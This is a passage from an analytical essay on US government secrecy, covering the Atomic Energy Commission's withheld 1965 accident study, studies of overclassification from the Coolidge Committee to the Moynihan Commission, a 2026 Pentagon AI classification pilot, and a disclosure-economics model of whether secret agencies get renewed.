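Some members of Congress could learn the Commission's secrets. The 1946 Act created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives, and required the Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". The 1954 Act extended this duty to "all" of the Commission's activities, and the committee enforced it aggressively.

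The Joint Committee's other powers were just as unusual. Both chambers sent it every bill on atomic energy, and it was the only joint committee that could recommend legislation. By the early 1960s it authorized the Commission's entire budget. Walker quotes two observers of the early postwar years who wrote that "the Joint Committee *was* Congress as far as atomic-energy matters were concerned." There was no rival committee where the Commission could seek allies, or to which legislators could turn if they doubted the Joint Committee's judgement.

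From the mid-1960s, critics of nuclear power complained that the committee did not supervise the Commission carefully. Walker calls the relationship symbiotic because each needed the other to achieve its aims, and he thinks public criticism drove them closer together. Chet Holifield, a California congressman who alternated as chairman with Senator John Pastore, was nicknamed "Mr. Atomic Energy" and accused opponents of "scare tactics".

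The committee was willing to fight the Commission. In 1956 Holifield and Senator Albert Gore tried to pass a bill requiring the Commission to build six reactors of different designs. The Commission wanted private industry to take the lead, and the House narrowly defeated the bill. Committee members also complained for years about slow licensing and burdensome rules. But these disputes were mostly about building reactors faster, so a critic who thought the Commission was moving too fast could expect little help from the committee.

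Congress seems to have wanted more information than the committee was sharing. In December 1974, Congress sent the President a bill from Senator Stuart Symington that required the committee's members to report to both chambers every year. According to the White House's *Enrolled Bill S. 3802 Nuclear Energy Reports* (1974), the reports were to use unclassified material and be suitable for open session as far as possible.

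### The withheld accident study

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because nuclear companies said they could not build reactors without government insurance. Private insurers offered up to $60 million in coverage, and the Act added $500 million. Before the vote, scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory had estimated that the worst accident they considered could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage. The Commission published their study, known as WASH-740.

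The Act applied only to plants licensed by August 1967, so Congress had to decide whether to renew it. At a hearing in 1964, Holifield asked, almost in passing, whether the Commission would update the Brookhaven study before it requested an extension. Commissioner James Ramey agreed.

Some officials hoped that experience with reactors would lead the new study to milder results than the 1957 study. But the new study assumed a plant that generated 1,000 megawatts of electricity, up from 100 to 200 in the earlier one. The Brookhaven team also would not count on safety equipment that might fail. On these assumptions, an accident could kill as many as 45,000 people, contaminate an area the size of Pennsylvania and cause $17 billion in damage. The team soon decided to leave out the casualty figures because they were very uncertain and would cause a strong reaction.

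Estimates of the probability of a catastrophe were not reassuring. The Commission hired the Planning Research Corporation, which examined records covering 1,500 reactor-years (the combined operating time of many reactors). The company concluded with 95 percent confidence that the chance of a catastrophe was no higher than one in 500 per reactor per year, because if the chance were that high, 1,500 reactor-years would pass without a catastrophe only about 5 percent of the time. The company's experts believed that the real risk was much lower, but there was too little operating experience to prove it.

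The Commission now had reason to worry about both high and low damage estimates. High estimates would help opponents of nuclear power, especially the coal industry. But if the study assumed that the safety systems worked, the estimated damage outside the plant would probably be so small that government insurance would look unnecessary. Clifford Beck, the regulatory official in charge of the update, suggested a short summary without damage figures and a detailed technical report some months later. He also showed the drafts to safety experts from the Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group, who urged the Commission to keep the results from the public.

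Commissioner John Palfrey argued for publishing the new study. He told his colleagues that they were treating the risk as small enough to impose on large populations but too large for reactor companies to bear. He thought withholding the study would make this position look even worse, but he eventually gave in. On June 18, 1965, Chairman Glenn Seaborg sent the Joint Committee a two-page letter that contained none of the new damage estimates. He wrote that major accidents had become even less likely, but that the consequences could be "substantially more" than the 1957 study had shown. Holifield had endorsed a draft of the letter.

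The Commission then tried to hide the study's existence. Ramey persuaded the editors of a trade journal not to mention it. David Pesonen, who had led a campaign against a reactor planned for Bodega Bay in California, asked Palfrey for a copy and was told that "no new report is in existence or contemplated." Pesonen accused the Commission of suppression in *The Nation* that October. Congress had already renewed the Act for ten years by an overwhelming majority.

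Walker thinks that engineers lost little, because the update contained no important discovery about reactor safety. The figures also described an extreme case in which every safeguard failed. Legislators lost more, because they were voting on whether to renew a program, and the agency that wanted the renewal had removed the most disturbing numbers from the evidence. The numbers would probably have strengthened the case for insurance, but they might also have led Congress to ask whether companies should build such large reactors near cities. The Joint Committee had the legal power to demand the estimates, but its chairman approved a letter that omitted them.

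The Commission apparently never classified the drafts. It kept them from the public by leaving them unfinished. The Freedom of Information Act might have helped Pesonen, but Congress did not pass it until 1966. WISE International, an antinuclear group, credits the Union of Concerned Scientists with using that law to force the update's publication in 1973.

### The end of the Commission

Secrecy did not prevent the breakup of the Atomic Energy Commission. The Energy Reorganization Act, which President Ford signed on October 11, 1974, split it into the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA). Both opened on January 19, 1975, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). ERDA became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.

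The critics' case rested largely on public evidence about commercial power plants. They argued that the Commission's rules on radiation, reactor safety, plant sites and pollution were too lax. Seismologists and geologists could argue openly about earthquake faults near proposed plants, and the Commission turned down applications for Bodega Head and Malibu. The most damaging document may have been the original WASH-740, which the Commission itself had published. Time magazine judged that its casualty figures had probably turned more people against nuclear plants than any critic's argument.

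In *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), the Senate Committee on Government Operations compared the Atomic Energy Commission's budgets for regulation and development with the growth of the industry, and used operating statistics that the Commission had collected from 27 power plants. It heard witnesses from the Union of Concerned Scientists, Friends of the Earth and Environmental Action, among others. None of the main criticisms seems to have depended on a classified document. The Commission had hidden the update of its reactor accident study, but critics had it by 1973.

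Criticism was only part of the reason Congress split the Commission. In 1971 President Nixon had proposed bringing scattered federal energy programs together, and he asked Congress to hurry during the energy shortage of late 1973. The Senate committee described separating regulation from promotion as an "additional purpose" of its bill, in response to growing criticism. The Commission itself had asked for that separation in 1973. Congress gave the Commission's functions to its successors, much as it later did with the Homeland Security office for weapons of mass destruction. The Act was therefore a judgement that one agency should not both promote and regulate nuclear power, and it left open whether the government needed to do everything the Commission had done.

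### The weapons program after 1974

The weapons program went to the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), along with the national laboratories and most energy research. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission had authority over civilian nuclear activities only, according to the commission's summary of its first 50 years. The agency that made nuclear weapons therefore still supervised the safety of its own plants, the kind of conflict of interest that Congress had just removed from commercial nuclear power.

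Congress may have reformed the Commission's open work and transferred its secret work without examining it. The Senate committee's report partly supports this reading. It has separate sections justifying the changes to energy research and to reactor regulation, but none for the weapons program, and it describes ERDA's main mission as developing the technology for national energy self-sufficiency. The timing is also consistent with this reading. Congress did not have Glenn's findings about Hanford until 1989, and ACHRE released documents on the motives for secrecy, including the 1947 memorandum, in December 1994. Both the memorandum and the record of the 1948 meeting were more than 25 years old when Congress voted to split the Commission.

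Congress did consider the weapons program, but apparently it relied heavily on the people responsible for it. In March 1974 the Senate committee heard from Donald Cotter, an assistant to the Secretary of Defense, and E. B. Giller, who managed the Commission's national security work. Even with all the facts, Congress might have left the program alone, since most members wanted the country to have nuclear weapons.

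Open records would not have guaranteed scrutiny either. Some of the radiation experiments that shocked the public in 1993 had appeared in medical journals and even the popular press when they took place, but few people had connected them or asked who was responsible.

The Commission's history shows that an agency can use secrecy to protect itself and that Congress can still break it up. It doesn't show how much secrecy prolonged the Commission's life, because no similar agency worked in the open. The nearest comparison is between the Commission's commercial and military sides, but they differed in more than secrecy. Commercial reactors needed licenses, which local opponents could contest, and faced a coal industry with the money and motive to attack them. Weapons plants had no licensing process or commercial rival, so they might have escaped reform in 1974 even if all their records had been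 public.

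## Overclassification and what commissions found secrecy to cost

Overclassification means classifying information that does not meet the standard, or classifying information at too high a level or for too long. Colonel Haywood's 1947 memorandum is unusual because it put an improper reason for secrecy in writing. Most overclassification seems to have more ordinary causes, such as caution, vague rules and the copying of old markings. Official reviews have described these causes in much the same terms since 1956, but they have had less success establishing how much overclassification there is or what it costs.

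### Forms of overclassification

Officials sometimes classify information that never met the standard. The Coolidge Committee (1956), made up of a former assistant secretary of defense and four retired officers, reviewed secrecy at the Defense Department. It found that staff used secrecy stamps on administrative papers, such as advice to superiors. The committee agreed that the department could keep such papers private, but for reasons unrelated to national security. It also objected to attempts to hide things the public could see, such as the shape of a test aircraft that the manufacturer had to roll out beside a public highway.

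Other information needs some protection, but officials put it at too high a level. Reasonable people will disagree about which of the three levels applies. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a senator from New York, chaired a commission on government secrecy that reported in 1997. In his *Chairman's Foreword*, he asked whether the government could really have created some 400,000 secrets in 1995 whose disclosure would each cause the "exceptionally grave damage" required for Top Secret. A high level also keeps information from people inside the government. After 1995, intelligence agencies lowered an estimated 95 percent of one kind of satellite imagery to Secret, so military staff, few of whom held higher clearances, could use it.

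Agencies also keep information secret for too long. In 1997 they still held more than 1.5 billion classified pages that were over 25 years old, according to the Moynihan Commission's *Summary of Findings and Recommendations*. Some of those pages were still sensitive, but many were not. Thomas Blanton, who directed the National Security Archive, a research group that requests and publishes secret records, gave an example in *Testimony of Thomas Blanton* (2016). In November 2016, the Pentagon's Joint Staff insisted on blacking out parts of a 1986 paper on strategy toward the Soviet Union, although another Pentagon office had released the whole paper in 2010.

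An agency may withhold a whole document because of one line. *Rethinking Classification*, a chapter of the Moynihan Commission's report, describes an intelligence agency's memo about a "family day" for employees' relatives. The memo was classified Confidential because its signer worked under cover, and it would have been unclassified without the name. Another agency classified the entire agenda of a meeting with the commission because one word revealed a secret relationship. Blanton found the same problem at the National Declassification Center, where one classified word can hold a document back for another review.

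### Why officials classify too much

An analyst who is unsure whether a report contains anything sensitive has reason to classify it. If she releases it and an adversary uses it, her superiors can trace the mistake to her, but needless classification goes unnoticed because the people who would have used the report do not know what they are missing. The Coolidge Committee found that superiors might severely criticize a subordinate for releasing sensitive information but rarely did so for over-protecting it, so staff classified when in doubt. A House subcommittee under John Moss gave much the same explanation in 1958.

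Outside enforcement was too weak to change the analyst's incentives. The Moynihan Commission found that ISOO, the office that supervises classification, had only once sent an agency a formal report on abuse. Between 1994 and late 1996 it conducted no on-site reviews of agencies' classified documents. Its director described its work as "overseeing agency oversight".

The rules also make caution easy to justify. The commission found that officials often classified anything that fit a listed category, without asking whether disclosure would cause damage. The category of intelligence sources and methods was especially easy to stretch. Agencies used it to withhold even material taken from newspapers and public broadcasts, on the theory that the choice of material could reveal how analysts work.

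If a listing in a classification guide is wrong, derivative classification repeats the error in every document based on it, because the staff who follow the guide have little reason to question its listings. In the 1990s most of these staff had little or no training, and few agencies required them to put their names to their decisions. Some did not realize that they were classifying anything.

Once the listing is corrected, someone still has to correct the documents, which means finding them, consulting the office that classified them and notifying everyone who holds a copy. The Coolidge Committee observed that classifying is "simple and expeditious" while declassifying is "involved and tedious".

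Officials overclassify for other reasons too. Some admitted to Moynihan's staff that they classified information improperly because they did not trust other agencies to protect it otherwise. Moynihan described a market in which agencies hold on to secrets until they can trade them for other secrets or for access. Ignorance probably explains a good deal of overclassification. The Center for American Progress' *9/11 Commission Puts Spotlight on Secrecy* quotes an official with 30 years in government who thought ignorance caused most improper classification. When Moynihan's staff asked why certain briefing slides were classified, one answer was "This is just the way we prepare our materials."

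The sources disagree about how often officials classify documents to hide something. The Coolidge Committee heard allegations that officials used classification to cover up administrative mistakes, but it found no instances and thought any such abuse was of minor importance. Its inquiry lasted three months and relied heavily on conversations with officials, who had little reason to volunteer examples. Senator John Kerry formed a different impression in the early 1990s while serving on a committee that read thousands of pages about missing American soldiers. He thought at most a couple of hundred pages still needed protection, and that most of the documents were secret "to hide negative political information". Kerry had read the files himself, but they covered only one politically sensitive subject.

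### The counts and their limits

The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) estimated that the government made 3.6 million classification decisions in 1995. The Columbia Journalism Review reports 92.1 million for fiscal year 2011, up 20 percent from the year before. ISOO's last government-wide count, for fiscal year 2017, was 58,501 original and 49 million derivative decisions, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*. ISOO has published no such count since, because the agencies' data were too poor and inconsistent to be useful.

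These figures are a weak guide to how much the government keeps secret. One decision may concern a one-page memo or a document of several hundred pages. In the 1990s agencies extrapolated from samples taken at different times and over different periods, and several admitted doing little to check their accuracy. The figures therefore do not show that the government had 25 times as many secrets in 2011 as in 1995. Electronic documents probably account for much of the increase, since every email that repeats a secret can count as a new decision. The apparent fall of almost half by 2017 is just as hard to interpret.

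The ratio of derivative to original decisions is more informative. It was about 16 to 1 from 1990 to 1995 and more than 800 to 1 in 2017. Even if both ratios are badly off, copying earlier decisions now accounts for almost all classification. This helps explain why cutting the number of original classifiers has disappointed reformers. That number fell from almost 60,000 in the early 1970s to fewer than 5,400 in 1995 and 1,661 in fiscal year 2024. But in the mid-1990s an estimated three million people in government and industry could classify derivatively.

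### Estimates of the share wrongly classified

The Moynihan Commission collected estimates that could hardly be further apart. The table adds two figures from Blanton.

| Who judged | What they judged | Share that did not need secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Science Board task force, 1970 | Scientific and technical information at the Defense Department | "Perhaps 90 percent" |
| Staff of two House subcommittees, 1985 | Everything then classified, under new rules that they proposed | Roughly 90 percent |
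| Rodney McDaniel, a former National Security Council official | Classification in general | 90 percent |
| ISOO, 1992 | Nearly 11,000 classified documents | 1.5 percent, and another 1.7 percent questionable |
| ISOO's director, 1996 | Classification in general | 5 to 10 percent "at most" |
| Thomas Kean, chairman of the 9/11 Commission, 2004 | Classified material that he read for the inquiry | 75 percent |
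| Interagency appeals panel, up to 2016 | Decisions that requesters appealed | Agencies overruled more than 70 percent of the time |

These sources disagree partly because they answered different questions. ISOO asked whether documents met the existing rules, which allow a great deal of secrecy, while the House staff asked how much would still qualify under stricter rules. McDaniel and Kean had both seen a lot of secret material, but they gave personal impressions and had not drawn samples. Kean was also reading about al-Qaeda after the attacks, when some of the information had presumably become less sensitive.

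ISOO's 1992 review came closest to measuring overclassification, but ISOO was part of the system it was judging. Even its low figure of 1.5 percent would mean about 54,000 needless classification decisions a year at the 1995 rate.

Blanton called the appeals panel's record a "hard data point", and it is good evidence about the cases the panel decides. Agencies had reviewed those documents and insisted on withholding them, and officials from other parts of the government usually disagreed. But those cases do not represent classified documents as a whole. Requesters pick documents they have some hope of getting, often old ones, and appeal only when an agency refuses. A reversal also means only that a document no longer needs all its secrecy, not that it was overclassified originally.

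A better measurement would take a random sample of classified documents and give it to independent reviewers who could not see the original markings, though even they might not agree. In one of Blanton's examples, an experienced reviewer read two copies of the same White House email a little more than a week apart. He blacked out the middle of the first copy and the top and bottom of the second. He later explained the difference by saying that different stories had been in the news.

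The Moynihan Commission's chapter presents the estimates side by side and concludes that measuring unnecessary classification precisely may be futile. It does not support Blanton's statement to Congress that the commission gave McDaniel's estimate "far more credence" than the insiders' figures.

### Reviews from 1956 to 1970

Defense Secretary Charles Wilson set up the Coolidge Committee to stop leaks. Its members consulted about 50 people, including officials, officers and journalists, and concluded that the Defense Department both withheld too much and leaked too much. They thought overclassification contributed to the leaks, since people who often see trivial papers stamped Secret stop respecting the stamp. They wanted senior officials to send overclassified papers back "with displeasure", fewer people to be allowed to mark papers Top Secret, and one official to take charge of declassification.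 They also recommended stern discipline for leakers and, in grave cases, grand jury summonses for the journalists who published the leaks. They thought the public was missing little, since the overclassified information was "not as a rule important for the public to know".

Congress had meanwhile created the Commission on Government Security, known as the Wright Commission after its chairman, the lawyer Loyd Wright. It worked for 18 months without a public hearing and reported in June 1957. The Moynihan Commission's *Major Reviews of the U.S. Secrecy System* summarizes its proposals, which were to abolish the Confidential level, let only agency heads make original classification decisions, train them better, and set up a central office to review the system. The Wright Commission warned that overclassification endangered national security, chiefly by slowing science and technology. But it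 also proposed making it a crime for anyone, including reporters, to disclose information they knew was classified.

Congress created neither the central office nor the new crime, and the Confidential level still exists. In *Testimony of Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan* (1997), Moynihan said that the report had changed nothing, particularly because its main recommendation amounted to censoring the press in advance.

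In 1970 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Defense Department, went much further. The task force, led by the physicist Frederick Seitz, found that the department's classification system needed "major surgery". Besides making the 90 percent estimate, it argued that secrecy slowed the flow of technical information among Americans and could easily do more harm than good by stifling criticism. It recommended that scientific and technical information stay secret for no more than five years, with few exceptions, and that the department review its existing classified material within two years. According to Blanton, it also suggested that the United States might gain more than it lost by abandoning secrecy altogether, though it did not think this practical.

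Agencies cut the number of original classifiers after reviews blamed excessive secrecy on having too many of them. The Moynihan Commission found that the changes after these and other reviews otherwise left the basic structure of the early Cold War classification system in place.

### The Moynihan Commission

Congress created the Moynihan Commission in 1994. Its *Report of the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy* (1997) was unanimous, although the commission's twelve members included Jesse Helms, a conservative Republican senator; John Podesta, later President Clinton's chief of staff; and John Deutch, a former director of the CIA.

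The report treats secrecy as a form of government regulation. Ordinary regulations control what citizens may do, so the government has to publish them. With secrecy, which controls what citizens may know, "the public cannot know the extent or the content of the regulation". Congress had ordered agencies to publish their rules in 1935 and had given citizens ways to challenge them in 1946, but the 1946 law exempted military and foreign affairs. A business can read a safety rule and lobby against it, but people can't contest the classification of a report they don't know exists. The comparison is not exact, because the executive orders on secrecy and ISOO's reports are public. But the public can't see how officials apply the rules to particular information.

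Moynihan took his explanation of why secrecy grows from the German sociologist Max Weber. In the passage that Harper's reprinted as *Weber Official Secrets and Bureaucratic Warfare* (2009), Weber argued that officials gain power by knowing things that others do not, and that keeping their knowledge secret protects them from criticism. He accepted that some work needs secrecy, but thought that officials' interest in power extends secrecy far beyond that work. He called the "official secret" bureaucracy's own invention. He added that officials naturally prefer a poorly informed and powerless parliament, as long as its ignorance does not hurt their interests. Weber's theory predicts secrecy even in agencies that obey the law, work well and have no scandal to hide.

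#### Uninformed policymakers

The commission's most striking example is VENONA, a project in which Army codebreakers began in 1946 to read Soviet messages that revealed spies in the American government. The FBI learned of the results from 1948 and the CIA in 1952. President Truman apparently never learned of them, or did not grasp what they meant, and he went on denouncing accusations that the messages supported. The Soviet government, however, had known about the project since 1948 because an American cipher clerk had told it. The official historians of VENONA still thought that secrecy was "not illogical" during the Korean War, when intelligence leaders did not want to give up any advantage. That is a poor reason for keeping the messages from the president, though it could justify keeping them from the public.

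In Moynihan's second example, policymakers had the information and ignored it. In the spring of 1960 the researcher Lloyd Free surveyed 1,000 Cubans and found overwhelming support for Fidel Castro. Free gave the results to American agencies a year before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion, which was meant to start an uprising against Castro. Moynihan suspected that officials would have paid more attention if the survey had been classified. This is speculation, but it fits the commission's complaint that officials undervalue public sources.

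#### Accountability and leaks

The Moynihan Commission argued that secrecy prevents the public from holding officials responsible. In its historical appendix, the commission's *After the Fall* recalls the American bombing of North Vietnamese forces in Cambodia in 1969 and 1970. Cambodians and Vietnamese knew about the bombing, but the American public did not find out until 1973. In the 1990s the Defense Department also kept information from most of Congress, exempting its most sensitive secret programs from normal reporting and telling only a few committee leaders about them, orally. In *Government still too good at keeping secrets* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1997), the transparency advocate Steven Aftergood wrote that secrecy had blocked the prosecution of environmental crimes at an unacknowledged military site in Nevada.

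Leaks make up for some of this secrecy, but unevenly. The Moynihan Commission found that loyal officials routinely leaked classified information to win policy disputes, which gave "a huge advantage to the least scrupulous players". An official who obeys the rules cannot answer a leak, because the rest of the evidence is still secret. The commission's report, *Secrecy*, gives an example from October 1996, when The Washington Times published details of a Top Secret CIA report on Russia's weakening control of its nuclear weapons. Supporters of an expensive missile defense system used the story to argue for it, although the CIA had also judged the risk of an unauthorized launch to be low.

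Punishment for leaks was also uneven. The commission thought senior officials no longer faced any penalty, whereas a civilian naval analyst had received two years in prison for giving a magazine photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier.

#### Money

The direct cost of protecting classified information was over $5.6 billion in 1995. The government spent $2.7 billion of this, not counting the CIA, and industry spent $2.9 billion. Blanton put the annual cost at more than $16 billion by 2016. These sums pay for things like guards, safes and background checks. They would be worth spending on information that needs protection, so they do not measure waste.

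#### The proposed statute

The commission concluded that presidents could not fix the system by order. Officials who disliked a new order could wait for the next president to replace it, and agencies never fully carried out the declassification rules in President Carter's order before President Reagan scaled them back. More than a year after a 1995 order abolished one secrecy marking, the National Security Agency was still using it on nearly every report that the commission examined. The proposed statute had these main provisions:

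- Officials could classify information only if there was a "demonstrable need" to protect it for national security.
- Classification standards would have to weigh the need for protection against the public benefit of disclosure. Officials would not classify information if there was significant doubt.
- Secrecy would end after ten years unless the agency certified again that the particular information needed protection, on the basis of current risks.
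- It would end after 30 years unless release would demonstrably harm a person or "ongoing government activities".
- The statute would give nobody authority to withhold information from Congress.
- A national center would coordinate declassification.

The ten-year limit would have ended classification by default unless the agency reviewed the secret again and gave a current reason to keep it. The three-year clause that Congress dropped from the Atomic Energy Act in 1954 was similar. But under the ten-year limit the agency would have made the decision itself, and a busy official might renew many secrets at once with little thought. The 30-year limit was stricter, but it had an exception for ongoing activities, which an agency that is still running can usually point to. This exception would matter most to outsiders who want to judge whether such an agency is still needed.

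A statute also guarantees less than the commission hoped. The Atomic Energy Act is a statute, yet it created the most sweeping secrecy in the government. The commission itself noted that ISOO had no authority over Restricted Data, which left 80 to 90 percent of the Energy Department's classification activity without independent oversight.

Moynihan had argued that protecting secrecy and reducing it help each other. The commission's vice chairman, Representative Larry Combest, called its recommendations basically sound, but wrote in *Protecting National Security Secrets in a "Culture of Openness"* that the two goals conflict in some respects.

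#### Results

Moynihan and Helms introduced the Government Secrecy Act in May 1997, with a companion bill in the House. Congress did not enact it, and Aftergood noted that summer that the sitting Congress had actively resisted changes in secrecy policy. The commission did persuade the National Security Agency to release the VENONA messages. The government eventually set up a National Declassification Center, but Blanton complained that it had little power over the agencies whose records it handled. The commission itself had recommended that those agencies keep the final decision.

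### The 9/11 Commission

Moynihan's commission argued that secrecy left policymakers uninformed. According to the Center for American Progress, the 9/11 Commission found in 2004 that secrecy had left policymakers without public support for strong action against terrorism before the attacks. The commission believed that American and foreign opinion might have been different if people had known more about al-Qaeda.

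The 9/11 Commission found that agencies had failed to share what they knew with each other. It recommended that the government reward officials for sharing information and publish how much it spends on intelligence. Congress acted on both recommendations. In 2004 it created a program for sharing information about terrorism, and in 2007 it required annual publication of the total intelligence budget. These changes were larger than those earlier reviews had achieved, perhaps because nearly 3,000 people had died in the attacks. But they mainly helped agencies share information and did little to stop officials from classifying too much.

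### The evidence for harm

Defenders of the classification system can fairly reply that these reviews rely on testimony and examples rather than measurements of harm. In 1995 the Defense Department's inspector general found the department's classification process "fundamentally sound". The Moynihan Commission conceded that the intangible costs of secrecy are difficult, perhaps impossible, to quantify.

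The commission's longest example shows how hard it is to tell how much harm secrecy did. In 1957 a Top Secret study known as the Gaither Report told President Eisenhower that the Soviet economy was more than a third the size of the American one and growing 50 percent faster. At those rates, it would overtake the American economy in 1998. The estimate was wildly wrong, and it influenced decades of military policy. The commission thought that open debate might have exposed the mistake, since few economists had worked on the report. But it admitted that secrecy was "not to be overblamed". The CIA had been publishing its estimates of Soviet output since 1959, and most outside economists had made the same mistake.

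The review bodies' agreement is some evidence, but weaker than it seems. Later reviewers read the earlier reports and interviewed the same kinds of people, so their findings were not independent. The Coolidge Committee's complaint about overclassification is more telling, because its members were almost all retired officers and it was appointed to stop leaks.

The benefits of secrecy are also hard to prove. The Moynihan Commission had difficulty describing recent wartime successes of secrecy because most were still classified. Outsiders who want proof of harm or benefit therefore depend on the agencies that hold it. The reviews make a strong case that officials have reasons to classify too much and often do. They are much less convincing on how much this has damaged government decisions, because nearly every example depends on guessing what better-informed people would have done.

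### Reform in 2026

Congress has not passed a general law on classification. Senators introduced a bipartisan bill in 2024, the Classification Reform for Transparency Act, and the Knight First Amendment Institute urged Congress in September 2026 to build on it. The institute wanted a strict legal definition of "damage to the national security", financial penalties for the leaders of agencies that habitually overclassify, and cash awards for employees who successfully challenge a classification. These measures would address the imbalance that the Coolidge Committee described, since officials would finally face penalties for withholding too much. Agencies would also have to publish audited counts of their decisions and spend the equivalent of 10 percent of their classification costs on declassification.

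In 2012 Nancy Soderberg, who then led the advisory Public Interest Declassification Board, told the President that the classification system was "compromised by overclassification". Five board members met on November 10, 2026 to discuss requests from Congress and a briefing on a new Air Force system that uses AI to classify information, according to the board's blog post *PIDB Executive Session Held on November 10, 2026*.

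The Pentagon's Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME) may affect more documents than any bill. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes an October memo in which Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg gave the department six months to begin a small trial of the system. If the trial succeeds, ACME is to become the single authoritative reference for all the department's original classification decisions. Feinberg blamed existing procedures for incorrect classifications and for delays that reduce public trust. In an earlier notice, the Air Force had complained of high error rates, frequent overclassification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. By November 24 the department was rolling out a new system for handling classified information, according to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system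 to improve classified information handling* (2026).

Software could remove some causes of overclassification because it does not tire or forget earlier decisions. It could also mark individual paragraphs in documents that a hurried official would classify whole. In a modest precedent from the 1990s, National Security Council staff could not send or print an internal email until they had certified whether it needed classification. A former official thought this had reduced the amount they classified. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Lawrence that automation could help with information that people over-protect, under-protect or mislabel. He also warned that the software might make mistakes faster, and that adversaries could piece together a secret from many releases that are harmless individually.

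ACME's effect on overclassification will probably depend on how its developers define a mistake. If they train or test it on past markings, it will repeat the errors in them, as derivative classifiers do now. The developers will also have the same incentives as the analyst, because releasing a secret could cause a scandal, while withholding a harmless page will probably go unnoticed.

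## Why secret evidence makes it hard to judge whether an agency is still needed

The official reviews of secrecy could not measure what it costs the government as a whole. Its effect on one kind of decision, whether to renew an agency, is easier to analyze, because economists have long studied what buyers should conclude when a seller withholds information. The argument that secrecy keeps unneeded agencies alive has four premises and a conclusion:

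1. Whether an agency deserves renewal depends on how great the danger would be without it, how much of that danger it removes, and what it costs.
2. The agency controls much of the evidence on the danger and on its own effect.
3. The agency would rather survive than close.
4. Outside reviewers often cannot tell whether the agency is withholding evidence because it must or because the evidence is unfavorable.
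5. Therefore, unneeded agencies survive more often than they would if the evidence were public.

This can happen without anyone lying or breaking a secrecy rule. But the conclusion does not always hold. In a simple model, whether it holds depends largely on how often an agency really has no choice about keeping its records secret.

### The renewal test

On the first premise, a legislature should renew an agency if

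r × D > C

Here D is the expected yearly harm if the agency closed, r is the share of that harm the agency prevents, and C is the agency's yearly cost. That cost includes its budget, the burden of its inspections, and any benefits people lose because the law forbids an activity.

Suppose the hypothetical cattle inspectorate costs $30 million a year and prevents 60 percent of the losses expected from disease. If those expected losses are $200 million a year, the inspectorate saves $120 million and should continue. If the disease retreats until the expected losses are $20 million, it saves only $12 million, which is less than it costs.

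D depends on what would replace the agency. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis 2004), a study of why politicians close agencies, cites Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary's 1996 testimony that most of her department's programs would continue even if Congress abolished it. If another agency would take over the inspections, D is smaller than the harm expected if inspections stopped. Closing an agency also has one-time costs, such as severance pay, and politicians can rarely recreate an agency they have closed. A legislature that is unsure of D therefore has some reason to wait, and may sensibly renew an agency that fails the test by a small margin.

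Legislatures often decide whether to keep an agency on other grounds. Carpenter and Lewis examined US federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that they were less likely to close when the deficit was high or the government was divided between the parties. In 1995 Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on science and technology. Republican leaders said they were closing it to save money, but many Republicans resented the office's expansion into subjects such as health care. The formula therefore describes how a good renewal review should work, but it predicts votes poorly. If legislators would vote the same way whatever the evidence, secrecy makes little difference.

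### Who knows how well the agency works

Outsiders can usually learn the most about cost, because budgets are mostly public and companies readily report what inspections cost them. Estimates of the danger may depend on intelligence reports, and estimates of the agency's effect may depend on inspection records. Officials can classify both, but they rarely control all the evidence. For example, seismologists could study earthquake faults near proposed reactors without asking the Atomic Energy Commission. An agency controls much more of the evidence if the activity it polices is hidden and only its own inspectors may look for it.

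A more serious objection to the second premise is that the agency's leaders may not have the evidence either. President Truman, for example, apparently did not know about the decoded Soviet messages. In *Deep Secrecy*, a law review article on how secrets differ in structure, Pozen (2010) argues that officials who keep a secret also cut themselves off from outsiders with relevant ideas and become more prone to groupthink. A field office that knows its inspections rarely work may be able to hide this from headquarters as easily as from Congress.

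This objection affects the leaders' motives more than the outcome of a review. Leaders who have never seen the evidence of failure will defend the agency with complete conviction. Reviewers see no such evidence whether the leaders suppressed an unfavorable study, never saw it or never commissioned one.

### If release costs nothing

In *Good News and Bad News*, the economist Paul Milgrom (1981) analyzed a salesman who may withhold information but cannot lie. Milgrom concluded that the buyer should assume the worst about anything withheld, and that the salesman will therefore disclose everything relevant. He credited Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

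The same reasoning applies to agencies. Suppose that each agency's need, r × D, is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and that every value is equally common. Each agency knows its own need and can prove it at no cost. If only agencies with a need above 0.9 publish their records, reviewers will assume that each silent agency has the silent group's average need, 0.45. Every silent agency above 0.45 then gains by publishing. Once those agencies have published, the average among the silent ones falls to 0.225, which gives more of them a reason to publish. This continues until every agency except the least needed one has a reason to publish. Economists call this process unraveling, and it happens without a disclosure law as long as reviewers are skeptical.

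The result depends on strong assumptions. Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) list two, that disclosure is free and that everyone knows the manager of a firm always has the information. Milgrom pointed out another, that the buyer in his model can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." A legislature cannot verify that statement when it comes from an agency with classified files.

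Milgrom also considered a buyer who can absorb only some of the salesman's data. The salesman then reports the most favorable items, and the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. Similarly, if an agency declassifies five successful operations for a hearing, legislators can assume that the operations still secret were no more impressive than the weakest of the five.

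A small, known cost of disclosure does not change much. In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, Smith shows that a firm facing such a cost will publish only if its value is above a threshold. If publishing had a cost equivalent to 0.1 on the scale of need, for instance because staff had to remove sources from each document, agencies below 0.2 would stay silent. Reviewers would correctly put the average silent agency at 0.1, so silence would not save an agency if legislators required a need of 0.3.

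### If some silence is unavoidable

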